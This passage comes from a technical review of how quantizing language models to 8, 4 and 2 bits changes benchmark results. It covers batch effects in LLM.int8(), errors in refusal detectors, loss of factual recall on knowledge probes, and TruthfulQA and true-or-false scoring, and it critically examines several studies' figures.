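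There is no independent standard for deciding which protocol is right. Abbas and colleagues recommend cloze scoring for small models and would accept an effect only when the different cloze rules agree on its direction and significance.

### Why TruthfulQA changes under one protocol only

On the version of TruthfulQA with a single correct answer per question, Abbas and colleagues found no significant change after quantization in any of their 48 tests with cloze scoring, but they found one in 10 of the 32 tests with lettered scoring. The released dataset always lists the correct answer first, so a quantized model that chooses the first option 5 percentage points more often than the original scores 5 points higher without being any more truthful. They found that the changes in lettered scores largely matched the shifts in how often each model chose the first option.

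Cloze scoring showed no effect, but a real loss of about one point could easily have gone unnoticed. In the first evaluation, accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points at 4 bits, but between 2.9% and 8.1% of the answers flipped. If 6% of the 817 answers flip, or 49 questions, the gains and losses have to differ by about 15 questions, or nearly 2 points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The required difference is larger after correcting for testing many models.

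### Batches and padding in LLM.int8()

To save time, evaluation software processes texts in batches and adds filler tokens, called padding, to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. With LLM.int8(), an answer depends on which other texts are in its batch, though it should not.

Abbas and colleagues scored six models on 500 HaluEval questions in four arrangements: in the original order, sorted by length, shuffled, and one at a time. For three of the models, they also compared single questions with and without padding. Repeating the same arrangement changed no answers, so the format is deterministic, but using a different arrangement changed up to 6.4% of them. For each model, rearranging the batch alone changed 57% to 119% as many answers as quantizing to 8 bits did.

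| Version | Answers changed by rearranging the batch | Answers changed by padding |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | At most 0.6% | At most 0.4% |
| LLM.int8(), default settings | 0.8 to 6.4% | 2.2 to 5.6% |
| LLM.int8(), rounding every activation | Up to 5.8% | Up to 7.4% |
| LLM.int8(), keeping activations at 16 bits | At most 0.6% | At most 0.4% |
| NF4 | At most 0.4% | At most 0.2% |

To choose which positions stay at 16 bits, the software searches the whole batch for activations above a threshold, which Dettmers and colleagues set at 6.0. One text with a large activation can therefore change how the software treats that position in all the others. This step does not fully explain the dependence on the batch, which remained in five of the six models when Abbas and colleagues switched the step off and the software rounded every activation. The change damaged the sixth model, SmolLM2-1.7B,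 too badly for its result to be informative. Keeping the activations at 16 bits removed the dependence in every model.

Rounding the activations magnifies tiny numerical differences. These differences arise because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) traces differences between batch sizes to this effect, since graphics processors add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. At 16 bits the differences are small and rarely change an answer.

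Suppose the largest activation for a token is 1.27, so one 8-bit step is 0.01. If another activation is 0.3649 in one batch and 0.3651 in a different batch, it rounds to 0.36 in the first and 0.37 in the second. Rounding has increased the difference from 0.0002 to 0.01, and the same thing happens to other activations in every layer. NF4 doesn't round activations, so the small differences stay small.

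Chen (2026), in *The Integer Alibi*, found a related problem in another 8-bit format that also rounds activations. Chen kept the model, prompts and graphics card the same and changed only the software routine that multiplies the 8-bit numbers. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, each of the two routines reproduced its own output exactly, but all 64 continuations in the largest test differed between them. Within a layer, the results differed by at most one step of the 16-bit format. As in the studies of margins, the tokens that changed were mostly those where the top two logits were close, and the margin predicted the changes with an AUROC of 0.94.

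Generated text is even more sensitive, because one changed token affects everything after it. When Abbas and colleagues shuffled 520 harmful prompts between batches, 92% of SmolLM2-1.7B's replies stayed identical at 16 bits, but only 4% did in LLM.int8(). A keyword detector classified 35 of the 8-bit replies differently after the shuffle, 15 in one direction and 20 in the other. The measured effect of quantization hardly changed, with the 8-bit refusal rate 9.2 points above the 16-bit rate in the original order and 10.0 points above it in the shuffled order. Uncontrolled batches therefore distort the count of individual LLM.int8() flips much more than the averages, and Abbas and colleagues advise scoring with a batch size of one.

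### Refusal detectors and other judges

A program had to judge free text to score the harmful prompts, and it made errors. Abbas and colleagues' first detector reported a refusal if one of 30 phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared in the first 200 characters. It missed refusals that one family of models wrote with a typographic apostrophe, and refusals that came after a long preamble. They corrected both faults and had two people label 90 replies. Judged by these labels, the corrected detector found 80% of the refusals, and 80% of the replies it flagged were refusals.

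The corrected detector measured a 4.7-point fall in refusals at 4 bits across the eight models. To estimate the true fall, the study sorted all replies into four groups by their results from the detector and from Llama Guard, a model that classifies harmful text, and used the human labels to estimate the share of refusals in each group. By this estimate, refusals fell by 3.6 points and harmful answers rose by 2.6. The other 1.1 points of the detector's figure were refusals it failed to recognize.

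This calculation assumes that the share of refusals or harmful answers within each group is the same at every bit width, so it ignores part of the problem the formula describes. If harmful answers were 2.6 points rarer within every group at 4 bits, the estimated rise would disappear. The human-annotated sample is too small to check this, since its estimate of the shift is 4.9 points with a confidence interval from −23 to 31. The two annotators also agreed only moderately before they settled their differences. The fall in refusals at 4 bits is well supported, since several independent detectors find it, but its size is less certain.

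A language model used as a judge can also give results close to those of a scoring program. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tests whether small GGUF models can still define rare words. Its scoring program seemed unreliable because some models appeared to define common words better as the bit width fell. A separate language model then graded the definitions without seeing which model or bit width had produced them. Across 194 comparisons, the losses measured by this judge and by the final version of the program differed by 2.5 points on average and had a correlation of 0.984.

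### Chat templates and quantizer settings

Companies that ship quantized models have argued that poor testing exaggerates the damage. One of them, Red Hat, published an evaluation of Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters in October 2024, and blamed public doubts about quantization on over-sensitive tests, models that react to chat template formatting, and badly tuned quantizers. A chat template is the set of markers that software puts around each message so the model can tell the user's words from its own. Red Hat did not measure how much the template contributed.

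Two versions of a model card give a rough idea of how much the test setup can matter. Neural Magic first reported a TruthfulQA score of 50.5 for its 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, against 54.0 for the original, a loss of 3.5 points. The later card, *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct quantized.w4a16*, gives new results and notes that Meta had changed the chat template. The original model's MMLU score fell from 69.4 to 68.3 between the two cards, nearly as much as the 1.4-point loss that the later card attributes to quantization. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024), the fuller paper on the evaluation, reports a TruthfulQA loss of only 1.7 points for a 4-bit copy of the same model. Neural Magic may have remade the copy in the meantime, so the smaller loss can't be attributed entirely to the new template.

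| TruthfulQA score | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 54.5 | 60.7 | 65.3 |
| 8-bit floating point, weights and activations | 54.3 | 60.6 | 65.3 |
| 8-bit integer, weights and activations | 54.7 | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| 4-bit integer, weights only | 52.8 | 59.8 | 65.3 |

A badly tuned quantized copy really is worse, so its low score is accurate, but it is a mistake to attribute that score to the bit width. Lee and colleagues had reported that an 8-bit integer copy of the 405-billion-parameter model scored 10 points below an 8-bit floating-point copy on a set of difficult tests. Kurtić and colleagues reduced the gap to 0.7 points. They chose the method and the sample text separately for each model size. Random tokens were good enough as sample text for the 8-bit copy of the smallest model but not for the larger ones, and the 70-billion-parameter model also needed SmoothQuant.

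Red Hat has a commercial interest in these results. Kurtić and colleagues also tuned their settings on the group of tests that includes TruthfulQA, which may have inflated the scores in the table. They checked the settings on a second, harder group, where the quantized copies kept at least 96% of the original's average score. On some of those tests, the smaller models were close to guessing even at 16 bits, so changes in their scores meant little.

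### Larger models and other formats

Abbas and colleagues did not test any model above 1.7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far their results on scoring apply to the models most people use. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that larger models can also have a position preference. Qwen3-1.7B lost 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from the first position to the second, but one set of worked examples in the prompt also worsened the bias of the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2. Asking the models to think step by step reduced the bias in almost all cases. These results don't show whether quantization shifts position preference in large models as it does in small ones.

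Abbas and colleagues also scored the multiple-choice questions as plain text, without the chat templates normally used with instruction-tuned models, and used only one layout for the lettered prompts. Red Hat's experience suggests that another layout could give different results.

Whether other formats round activations should determine whether they show the same dependence on batches. Chen's results support this for 8-bit formats, including one test on an 8-billion-parameter model. GPTQ and AWQ round only weights and should behave like NF4, though Abbas and colleagues tested neither. GGUF is harder to predict because llama.cpp rounds activations briefly inside some operations.

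## Loss of factual knowledge

Short-answer factual questions avoid the option-order problem of multiple-choice tests. They also test recall of stored facts, which rounding the weights could plausibly erase. A model can calculate a sum, but it can give the year a museum opened only if its weights contain that year.

### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) built a benchmark of 1,400 questions of this kind. The name refers to a limit from information theory. If a founding year could lie anywhere between 1500 and 2025, specifying it takes about 9 bits, and a model must store those bits however much its architecture or training improves. Li therefore left out questions that a model could answer by rule, such as arithmetic on years.

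The questions form seven tiers of 200, ordered by obscurity. One T1 question is which strait separates Sicily from mainland Italy, and one T7 question is what year a small bridge in a Spanish village opened. Six reference models of increasing ability set the tier boundaries. T3, for example, holds questions that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 answers correctly and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 does not. Another language model grades the answers. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the seven tier scores. Li simplified the scoring after two outside readers found that an earlier version didn't match its description, and also removed 89 ambiguous questions.

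### Which bit widths lose facts

In August 2026, Migdał, in *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*, ran the benchmark on 55 quantized versions of Qwen3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Some versions came from Unsloth and Bartowski, two publishers of quantized files, and others from llama.cpp's own converter. These are the original's scores at 16 bits:

| Tier | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 | T7 |
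|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 99.5% | 97.5% | 78.5% | 38% | 10% | 3% | 4% |

The average is 47.2%. Versions with 5 bits or more per weight, whose files are larger than 20 GB, showed no visible loss. Accuracy dropped among the 3-bit versions and fell more steeply among the 2-bit ones. Migdał calls an 8-bit version a safe bet and thinks a good 4-bit one, such as Bartowski's Q4_K_M, is likely to be fine. The bit width at which quality visibly drops depends on the task. When Migdał earlier asked the same model to draw a pelican on a bicycle, quality dropped only slightly even at 3 bits and in some 2-bit versions.

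As the files got smaller, the model lost the most obscure facts first. This loss could barely show up in the two hardest tiers, because the original model answered only about 14 of their 400 questions correctly, so losing all 14 would lower the average by just one point. Most of the drop in the average probably comes from T3 to T5, where the original model answered only some of the questions.

Migdał also measured each version's mean KL divergence from the original, which correlated with accuracy at −0.981. The large differences at 2 and 3 bits would produce a high correlation on their own, so this isn't evidence that KL divergence can rank the versions above 5 bits. The correlation also comes from a single model, and Almeida Felicio found KL divergence less reliable for comparisons between models.

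The test is one author's work, published on a software company's blog. Three academic studies of other models support its main result. The first, *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives more precise figures for 8 and 4 bits. It tested four sizes of Qwen2.5 on 9,696 queries, each about a single fact such as a country's capital. The table shows the share of correct answers.

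| Model | 16-bit original | bitsandbytes 8-bit | bitsandbytes 4-bit | AWQ 4-bit | GPTQ 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 63.3% | 63.0% | 60.7% | 60.6% | 60.1% |
| 14B | 73.1% | 73.1% | 70.3% | 70.6% | 25.2% |
| 32B | 72.5% | 72.4% | 70.5% | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| 72B | 78.3% | 78.2% | 76.8% | 76.7% | 76.8% |

The 8-bit copies stayed within 0.3 points of the originals. The 4-bit copies lost 1.0 to 3.2 points, with the smallest losses in the two largest models, except for the GPTQ copy of the 14B model, which scored 25.2%. That score probably reflects a faulty file or setup, since the other two 4-bit copies of the same model scored above 70%. Migdał's test has far fewer questions, so losses of 1 to 3 points are hard to detect there.

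Below 4 bits, the damage depends heavily on the method. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about people, places and works. With GPTQ quantization, 22.3% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers became wrong at 4 bits, 53.0% at 3 bits and 97.3% at 2 bits. The paper's printed formula divides by all the questions, but the original model answered only 26.0% of them correctly, so a loss of 97.3% makes sense only as a share of those correct answers.

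AWQ and OmniQuant, which tunes its rounding through short optimization runs, also collapsed at 2 bits. Llama's accuracy on PopQA fell to 1.9% or less with all three methods, but AQLM's 2-bit copy scored 12.3%. At 4 bits, however, AQLM did worse than GPTQ, losing 56.5% of the previously correct answers. It also lost more at 3 bits (73.1%) than at 2 bits (59.2%). More bits should not make a method worse, so this study may have used poor settings for AQLM.

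### Why accuracy follows a line across models and a curve within one

Li scored 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, and a linear fit to the logarithm of size explained 91% of the variation. In Migdał's quantized versions, by contrast, accuracy is flat for large files and drops steeply for small ones.

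Li explains the line by how often facts appear in text. A few facts appear on many web pages and most appear on very few, and models with more parameters memorize rarer facts. As models grow, accuracy on each tier follows an S-shaped curve that starts near zero. The T1 curve rises among very small models and the T5 curve among very large ones, and the average of these staggered curves is close to a straight line.

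The choice of reference models also affects the slope. The models that set the first five boundaries have 0.5, 7.6, 32, 235 and about 1,000 billion parameters, so four tiers span a 2,000-fold range of sizes, or 3.3 tenfold increases. Each tier is worth a seventh of the score, or 14.3 points, which works out at about 17 points per tenfold increase, close to the 15.9 that Li measured. However, the design does not fully explain the straight line. Published scores on SimpleQA, a separate test of factual questions, fit a straight line about as well, but only for ten models.

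Each step from 16 bits to 8, 4 and then 2 halves the file size but increases the rounding errors by much more than a factor of two. With the simplest rounding rule, the error in a weight can reach 0.4% of the largest weight in its group at 8 bits, 7% at 4 bits and 50% at 2 bits. Small errors change the model's answer only when two answers were nearly tied, so accuracy barely changes until the errors approach the size of the weights.

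Li cites two estimates of how much knowledge a model can store, about 2 and about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a model with 27 billion parameters, that is about 7 to 12 GB of facts, compared with 54 GB for the 16-bit file. These estimates imply that a quantizer can remove a lot of precision before it has to remove facts, with the limit somewhere between 4 and 2 bits per parameter. This is only a rough guide, because the estimates concern what training can put into the weights, and a rounding method may destroy some facts long before the limit.

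Migdał adds that training a smaller model still fits its weights to the training text, while quantization is only meant to keep the model close to the original, regardless of what the text contained. Migdał therefore expects quality to fall faster at very low bit widths than it would with a smaller trained model.

### Quantized large models and smaller full-precision ones

In the plain Q4_0 format, which uses about 4.5 bits per weight including the scales, the 27-billion-parameter model takes up about as much memory as a 16-bit model with 7.6 billion parameters. As a rough estimate from Li's line, a 7.6-billion-parameter model scores about 8.8 points lower than a 27-billion-parameter one. If the 4-bit copy loses only a point or two, it can answer many more factual questions than the small model.

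Individual models can differ from the line by as much as this advantage. Li's 90% prediction interval covers a factor of about 3.2 in size either way, or about 8 points of accuracy. Wang and colleagues' results include an example in each direction. The 4-bit AWQ copy of the 14B model scored 70.6%, well above the 63.3% of the 16-bit 7B model, and takes up about half the memory. The 4-bit AWQ copy of the 32B model scored 71.5%, slightly below the 73.1% of the 16-bit 14B model, though it also needs much less memory. Rounding explains only part of the second result, because the 32B original also scored below the 14B original.

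When memory is limited, it is often more useful to compare two quantized models that take up the same space. For example, a 27-billion-parameter model at 2.25 bits per weight is as large as a 13.5-billion-parameter model at 4.5 bits. Halving the number of parameters loses about 4.8 points on Li's line, so the larger model is better only if the extra rounding loses fewer points than that. Above 4 bits, the larger model will usually be better, but near 2 bits it depends on the model and method. With GPTQ, AWQ or OmniQuant at 2 bits, the larger model would be close to useless.

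These comparisons cover only factual recall. Li found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, rose by about 2 points a month among models of the same size, while accuracy on the knowledge probes hardly changed with release date. A newer small model may reason better than an older large one and still answer fewer questions about obscure facts. Li's scores can also understate how many facts a cautious model has stored, because refusals count as errors.

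### What happens to a lost fact inside the model

A wrong answer at 4 bits doesn't prove that rounding has erased the fact. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined this in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, using GPTQ copies of four models. They gave the models short statements to complete, such as "The capital of [X] is", and counted those that the 16-bit original got right and the 4-bit copy got wrong.

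| Model | Correct at 16 bits | Of these, wrong at 4 bits | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7,777 | 2,116 | 27.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,055 | 497 | 12.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 4,294 | 507 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6,375 | 774 | 12.1% |

The counts leave out answers that changed from wrong to right, so they overstate the fall in accuracy. Llama's large loss is similar to the 22.3% that Wu and colleagues measured on different questions, which suggests that this model is unusually sensitive to 4-bit GPTQ.

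In the 4-bit version of Llama, the correct answer usually dropped a few ranks but stayed among the five most probable tokens. In the 2-bit version, it typically fell to a rank in the thousands, and the model produced common words such as "the". Zhou and colleagues also converted the activations after each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. At 4 bits, the correct answer's probability still rose in the middle and later layers, but less than in the original model. At 2 bits, it stayed near zero in every layer.

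The 4-bit copy often recovered the right answer when its early-layer activations at the last token of the subject's name were replaced with the original model's, so its later layers could still use the information. The same change had no effect on the 2-bit copy.

Part of the loss comes from the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention steps. Earlier research describes these layers as a memory in which incoming activations switch on certain neurons, and those neurons add stored content to the result. In the 2-bit copy of Llama, rounding reversed the sign of more than 30% of the inputs that switch neurons on or off. The most active 1% of neurons in the copy and in the original had an overlap of only about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same neurons. At 4 bits, most of the same neurons were still active, and the layers' output had a similarity of about 0.8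 to the original's even on facts that the 4-bit copy got wrong.

Zhou and colleagues also rounded one kind of matrix at a time to 4 bits in Llama and retested the 2,116 lost facts. The model still got 89.7% of them right when only the query and key matrices were rounded, compared with 54.4% for the value matrices and 38.0% for the feed-forward layers as a whole. This is further evidence against linking lost answers to the query and key weights, which Rababah and colleagues found to be the most distorted at low bit widths.

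Zhou and colleagues kept Llama's first two layers at 8 bits and the rest at 4, which recovered 67.9% of the lost answers and raised the average bit width only to 4.25. This supports their view that the facts survive in a weakened form, but the percentage probably overstates the benefit because they selected questions that one particular 4-bit copy got wrong. Almost any other copy with different rounding errors would get some of those questions right.

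To trace where a quantized model loses a fact, Wang and colleagues attributed correct answers to particular layers and neurons. They also tested two-step recall. To name the birthplace of the composer of *Prince Igor*, for example, a model first has to retrieve Borodin, whom the question doesn't mention. They measured how strongly the activations in a layer point to Borodin, and compared the model's answer with the one it gives when the question names him. Across all their tests, which also covered the explanations that models write, they concluded that quantization causes a loss of information that is more pronounced in smaller models. Quantization could raise or lower individual measures, depending on the quantization method and the test.

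### Rare facts and common facts

Migdał's results suggest that obscure facts are the most fragile, but Wu and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They split the PopQA questions into three equal groups by how many views the subject's Wikipedia page receives. For each group, they divided the compressed model's accuracy by the original's to get the share of accuracy retained. For example, if accuracy falls from 50% to 40% on popular subjects and from 10% to 9% on rare ones, the popular group retains 80% of its accuracy and the rare group 90%.

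The rare group kept a larger share of its accuracy than the popular group in 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting. The popular group was still the most accurate in absolute terms, except where the model had collapsed. Only 36 of the combinations used quantization. The others used pruning, which generally produced larger differences. For 4-bit GPTQ, AWQ and OmniQuant, the share each group kept was within 5.3 points of the share kept on the whole test.

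Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis on Head-to-Tail, a set of about 18,000 questions on films, books, academic research and general knowledge. The rare group again kept a larger share in 82 of the 105 combinations. The result is weaker when the count includes only correct answers that became wrong, and not wrong answers that became correct. By that measure, the popular group lost more in 93 combinations on PopQA but in only 48 on Head-to-Tail, slightly less than half. These results are good evidence that compression doesn't erase facts about rare subjects faster than others, but there is much less evidence that it generally preserves them better.

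The two studies also define rarity differently. Li's tiers depend on which models can answer a question, so they partly measure how firmly models tend to store the answer. PopQA ranks questions by the popularity of their subject, which is a weaker guide to how well models know any single fact. On Li's Wikidata questions about subjects with pages in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got the name right 72.8% of the time but the founding year only 47.3%. A question about a famous bridge can therefore ask for a fact that few pages mention. The popular group in PopQA probably contains many such weakly stored facts, and rounding can easily change a model's answers about them.

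The rare group may also contain answers that a model can guess. PopQA includes questions about a person's occupation or the country a place is in, and a model can often answer these from the name alone without having stored the fact, so rounding has less to damage. Li designed the probes to limit such guessing and gives an answer about a researcher full marks only if it includes a paper, institution or co-author that the judge can verify.

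Neither study measured the original model's margin on each question. If small margins explain the flips, the model first loses the facts it could barely recall, and a subject's fame matters only to the extent that it affects how well the model recalled them. Testing this would require sorting the questions by both margin and popularity.

### Concepts that a model brings up unprompted

All these tests cover facts that the researchers chose in advance. In *DecompressionLM*, Hong and You (2026) instead gave a model a broad prompt for concepts in a field, such as US law, and counted the different concepts in 8,192 short continuations.

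Hong and You chose the continuations without randomness. Their software divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It picks the token whose section contains a given number, then divides that section in the same way for the following token, so one number determines a whole continuation. They used numbers spread evenly over the interval, starting with 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8, and gave every copy the same numbers. The table shows the number of legal concepts found with continuations of up to 16 tokens.

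| Version | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 384 | 5,259 |
| GPTQ 8-bit | 371 | 5,241 |
| bitsandbytes 4-bit | 335 | 4,029 |
| AWQ 4-bit | 1,052 | 6,878 |
| GPTQ 4-bit | 55 | 1,502 |

The 8-bit copies matched the originals, but the 4-bit GPTQ copies produced far fewer concepts. The 4-bit copies were probably broken, though Hong and You attribute the fall to the GPTQ method. When Llama's 4-bit GPTQ copy explained concepts, its mean perplexity was around 100,000, which is close to random guessing among the model's roughly 128,000 tokens. The original's was about 2.5. Wu and colleagues' 4-bit GPTQ copy of the same Llama model had a perplexity of 8.4 on Wikipedia text, compared with 7.1 for the original. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the 4-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5 7B scored only about 3 points below the original on factual recall.

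The increase under AWQ is harder to interpret. It appeared in all four fields that Hong and You tested, and Qwen's AWQ copy produced 1.4 to 2.7 times as many concepts as the original. They suggest that AWQ makes rarer concepts easier to reach, and they caution that the count covers what a model produces under this procedure, not everything stored in its weights. A copy could also produce more concepts because rounding has made its output more random. Looking up each concept in a reliable source would help to separate the two explanations. Hong and You did this with a database of US court documents, but to compare 21 different models rather than bit widths of the same model. On average, 27.8% of the concepts from those models did not appear in any document, so some of the AWQ copies' extra concepts may be invented.

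## Imitative falsehoods and true-or-false judgements

Tests of factual recall contain few popular misconceptions, so they leave open whether rounding makes a model repeat imitative falsehoods more often.

### Misconceptions and forgotten facts

In the TruthfulQA paper, Lin and colleagues use answers from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to illustrate the difference between incomplete learning and an imitative falsehood. GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (the correct answer is 152,643) because it had not learned multiplication well enough from its training text. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave a true but useless reply about mirrors being glass that reflects light. Better learning should remove the arithmetic error, but it makes the superstition more likely.

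Lin and colleagues tested whether odd wording was the cause by changing one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on the edited questions but worse on the originals.

Rounding could plausibly make a model more or less truthful. If a quantized model behaves like a smaller one, the 2021 results suggest that it should repeat fewer misconceptions. However, that trend does not hold for the models people quantize now. Kurtić and colleagues found that the largest Llama 3.1 model scored about 11 points higher on TruthfulQA than the smallest. Developers train such models further after the models have learned to predict text, and this probably teaches them to prefer true answers to popular ones. By this reasoning, a quantized model that behaves like a smaller one should score lower.

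Rounding mostly changes a model's answer when the alternatives were nearly tied. It would bring back some misconceptions where later training had made the truth only slightly more likely, but it would also correct some answers where the popular error was only slightly more likely, so the net effect has to be measured.

The most detailed study is *Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025), which tests 4-bit and 2-bit copies of popular open models. Its test set, TruthfulnessEval, combines TruthfulQA with several thousand true-or-false statements.

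### How TruthfulQA is scored

The multiple-choice form normally uses cloze scoring and has three scores:

- **MC1** offers four or five options, only one of them true. It is the share of questions on which the true option has the highest probability.
- **MC2** uses several true and several false answers. As *No One Size Fits All* (2026) explains, it is the share of the total probability that goes to the true ones.
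- **MC3**, in Fu and colleagues' definition, is the share of questions on which every true answer has a higher probability than every false one.

The question about knuckles can serve as an example, with made-up probabilities.

| Reference answer | True? | Original | Quantized copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular happens | Yes, best answer | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| You may annoy the people around you | Yes | 0.006 | 0.006 |
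| You may develop arthritis | No | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| Your fingers will grow longer | No | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The original scores 0 on MC1, because arthritis has the highest probability, and 0.036 / 0.080 = 0.45 on MC2. The copy scores 1 on MC1 but only 0.53 on MC2. Both score 0 on MC3, because the answer about annoying people is still less probable than arthritis. MC1 is therefore the most sensitive to small changes near a tie.

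Fu and colleagues describe MC2 differently, as the share of questions on which the true answers together have more probability than the false ones. Under that definition, the original in this example would score 0 and the copy would score 1, so their MC2 figures may not be comparable with those of other studies.

In the generation form, the model writes its own answer and a judge grades it twice. **Truth** is the share of replies that contain no false statement. "I have no comment" counts as true, so a model could reach 100% by never answering. **Info** is the share that give the user some relevant information, so a model that never answers would score poorly on it. Many papers multiply the two averages to get **Truth × Info**, as Fu and colleagues do with GPT-4o as the judge.

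The product of the truth and informativeness rates can differ widely from the share of replies that are both true and informative. For the best model in the TruthfulQA paper, 58% of replies were true, 21% were both true and informative, and 42% were informative but false. In total, 63% were informative, so the product is about 37%, well above the actual 21%. The two figures would match only if truth and informativeness were unrelated, and they rarely are, because evasive replies count as true and confident misconceptions count as informative.

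### True-or-false statements at 4 and 2 bits

For the true-or-false part of TruthfulnessEval, the model reads a statement and has to answer "True" or "False". Fu and colleagues took 3,167 simple statements on six topics from earlier work, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" or "Indium has the symbol As" (false). They used four forms:

- affirmative statements, as written
- negated statements, with "not" inserted
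- conjunctions, which join two statements with "both … and"
- disjunctions, which join two with "either … or"

The sampling keeps the combined statements balanced between true and false. For example, each half of a conjunction is true with probability 1/√2, so both halves are true half the time. A fifth set, CommonClaim, has 4,450 statements that GPT-3 wrote and people labelled according to common knowledge. Many are vague or debatable, such as "Bananas are believed to be one of the oldest fruits in the world".

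The study covers seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. It includes eleven 4-bit copies, made with AWQ or GPTQ, and seven 2-bit copies, made with AQLM with or without PV-tuning. Fu and colleagues downloaded published copies instead of making their own. The table shows accuracy for three of the models.

| Model and version | Affirmative | Negated | Conjunction | Disjunction | CommonClaim |
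|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16-bit | 97.17 | 93.24 | 94.95 | 55.91 | 76.96 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 95.11 | 91.81 | 90.36 | 54.60 | 76.04 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 96.79 | 93.43 | 94.93 | 59.43 | 74.94 |
| AQLM with PV-tuning, 1x16, 2-bit | 85.11 | 92.03 | 91.34 | 48.78 | 75.93 |
| AQLM with PV-tuning, 2x8, 2-bit | 68.48 | 49.41 | 81.08 | 63.45 | 73.21 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, 16-bit | 96.25 | 93.27 | 91.81 | 58.20 | 78.51 |
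| AWQ, 4-bit | 94.06 | 90.35 | 73.73 | 41.55 | 70.44 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 95.87 | 93.49 | 93.35 | 55.37 | 78.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 16-bit | 98.03 | 97.15 | 96.67 | 90.21 | 79.32 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 97.58 | 96.25 | 95.58 | 86.34 | 74.87 |
| AQLM with PV-tuning, 1x16, 2-bit | 97.17 | 94.82 | 93.40 | 83.98 | 75.43 |

At 4 bits, most scores fall little, if at all. None of the eleven copies lost more than 3 points on affirmative or negated statements. The clear exception is the AWQ copy of Qwen2.5 14B, which lost 18 points on conjunctions, 17 on disjunctions and 8 on CommonClaim. The GPTQ copy of the same model lost almost nothing, so bit width alone can't explain the drop. In Wang and colleagues' tests of factual recall, a GPTQ copy of this model failed while the AWQ copy did well. Individual files or setups seem to be at fault in both cases.

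The 2-bit results depend on the size of the model and the codebook. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 lost 1 to 6 points. The two 2-bit copies of the 8-billion-parameter model lost much more, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which did worse. In the text, the 1x16 variant falls by up to 40%, and the 2x8 variant is recommended as a remedy. In the table, however, the 2x8 variant falls from 93.24 to 49.41 on negated statements, which is no better than guessing, while the 1x16 variant scores 92.03.

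The table is more plausible than the text. Both variants offer 65,536 possible patterns for each group of eight weights, but the 1x16 variant's single codebook can hold any patterns, while the 2x8 variant can only use sums of entries from its two codebooks. The 2x8 variant should therefore fit the original weights less closely. The 2x8 copy of Mistral 7B v0.2, which had no PV-tuning, fell from 86.16 to 52.74 on negated statements, and no 1x16 copy had a comparable drop. The 2x8 variant of Llama also scores lower than the 1x16 variant on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice tasks.

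The disjunction scores are a poor measure of truthfulness at any bit width. On most topics, the two halves of a disjunction are never both true, so a model that wrongly required both to be true would answer "False" every time and score 50%. Several of the 16-bit models score between 55% and 62%. At 16 bits, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral v0.3 scored 84.76% and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 71.51%, which does not fit Fu and colleagues' suggestion that the ability to handle "or" emerges with size. Fu and colleagues also do not report how often each model answered "True", so a quantized copy that scored lower may have merely shifted towards one of the two words without losing any knowledge, as happened with "yes" in some of Abbas and colleagues' tests.

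The rows for the largest Qwen model need particular caution. The results table labels every version Qwen2 72B, but the paper's list of downloaded files shows Qwen2.5 72B for the 16-bit and 4-bit versions and Qwen2 72B for the 2-bit ones. If the list is right, the difference between the 4-bit and 2-bit rows reflects both coarser rounding and a change of model.

### TruthfulQA at 4 and 2 bits

TruthfulnessEval has TruthfulQA results for only two models. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

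| Version | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | Truth | Info | Truth × Info |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 38.61 | 58.70 | 30.45 | 60.11 | 27.46 | 16.51 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 36.45 | 56.46 | 29.18 | 59.62 | 23.29 | 13.88 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 36.32 | 56.71 | 28.84 | 59.22 | 23.74 | 14.05 |
| AQLM with PV-tuning, 1x16, 2-bit | 31.89 | 51.70 | 24.92 | 59.74 | 44.17 | 26.39 |
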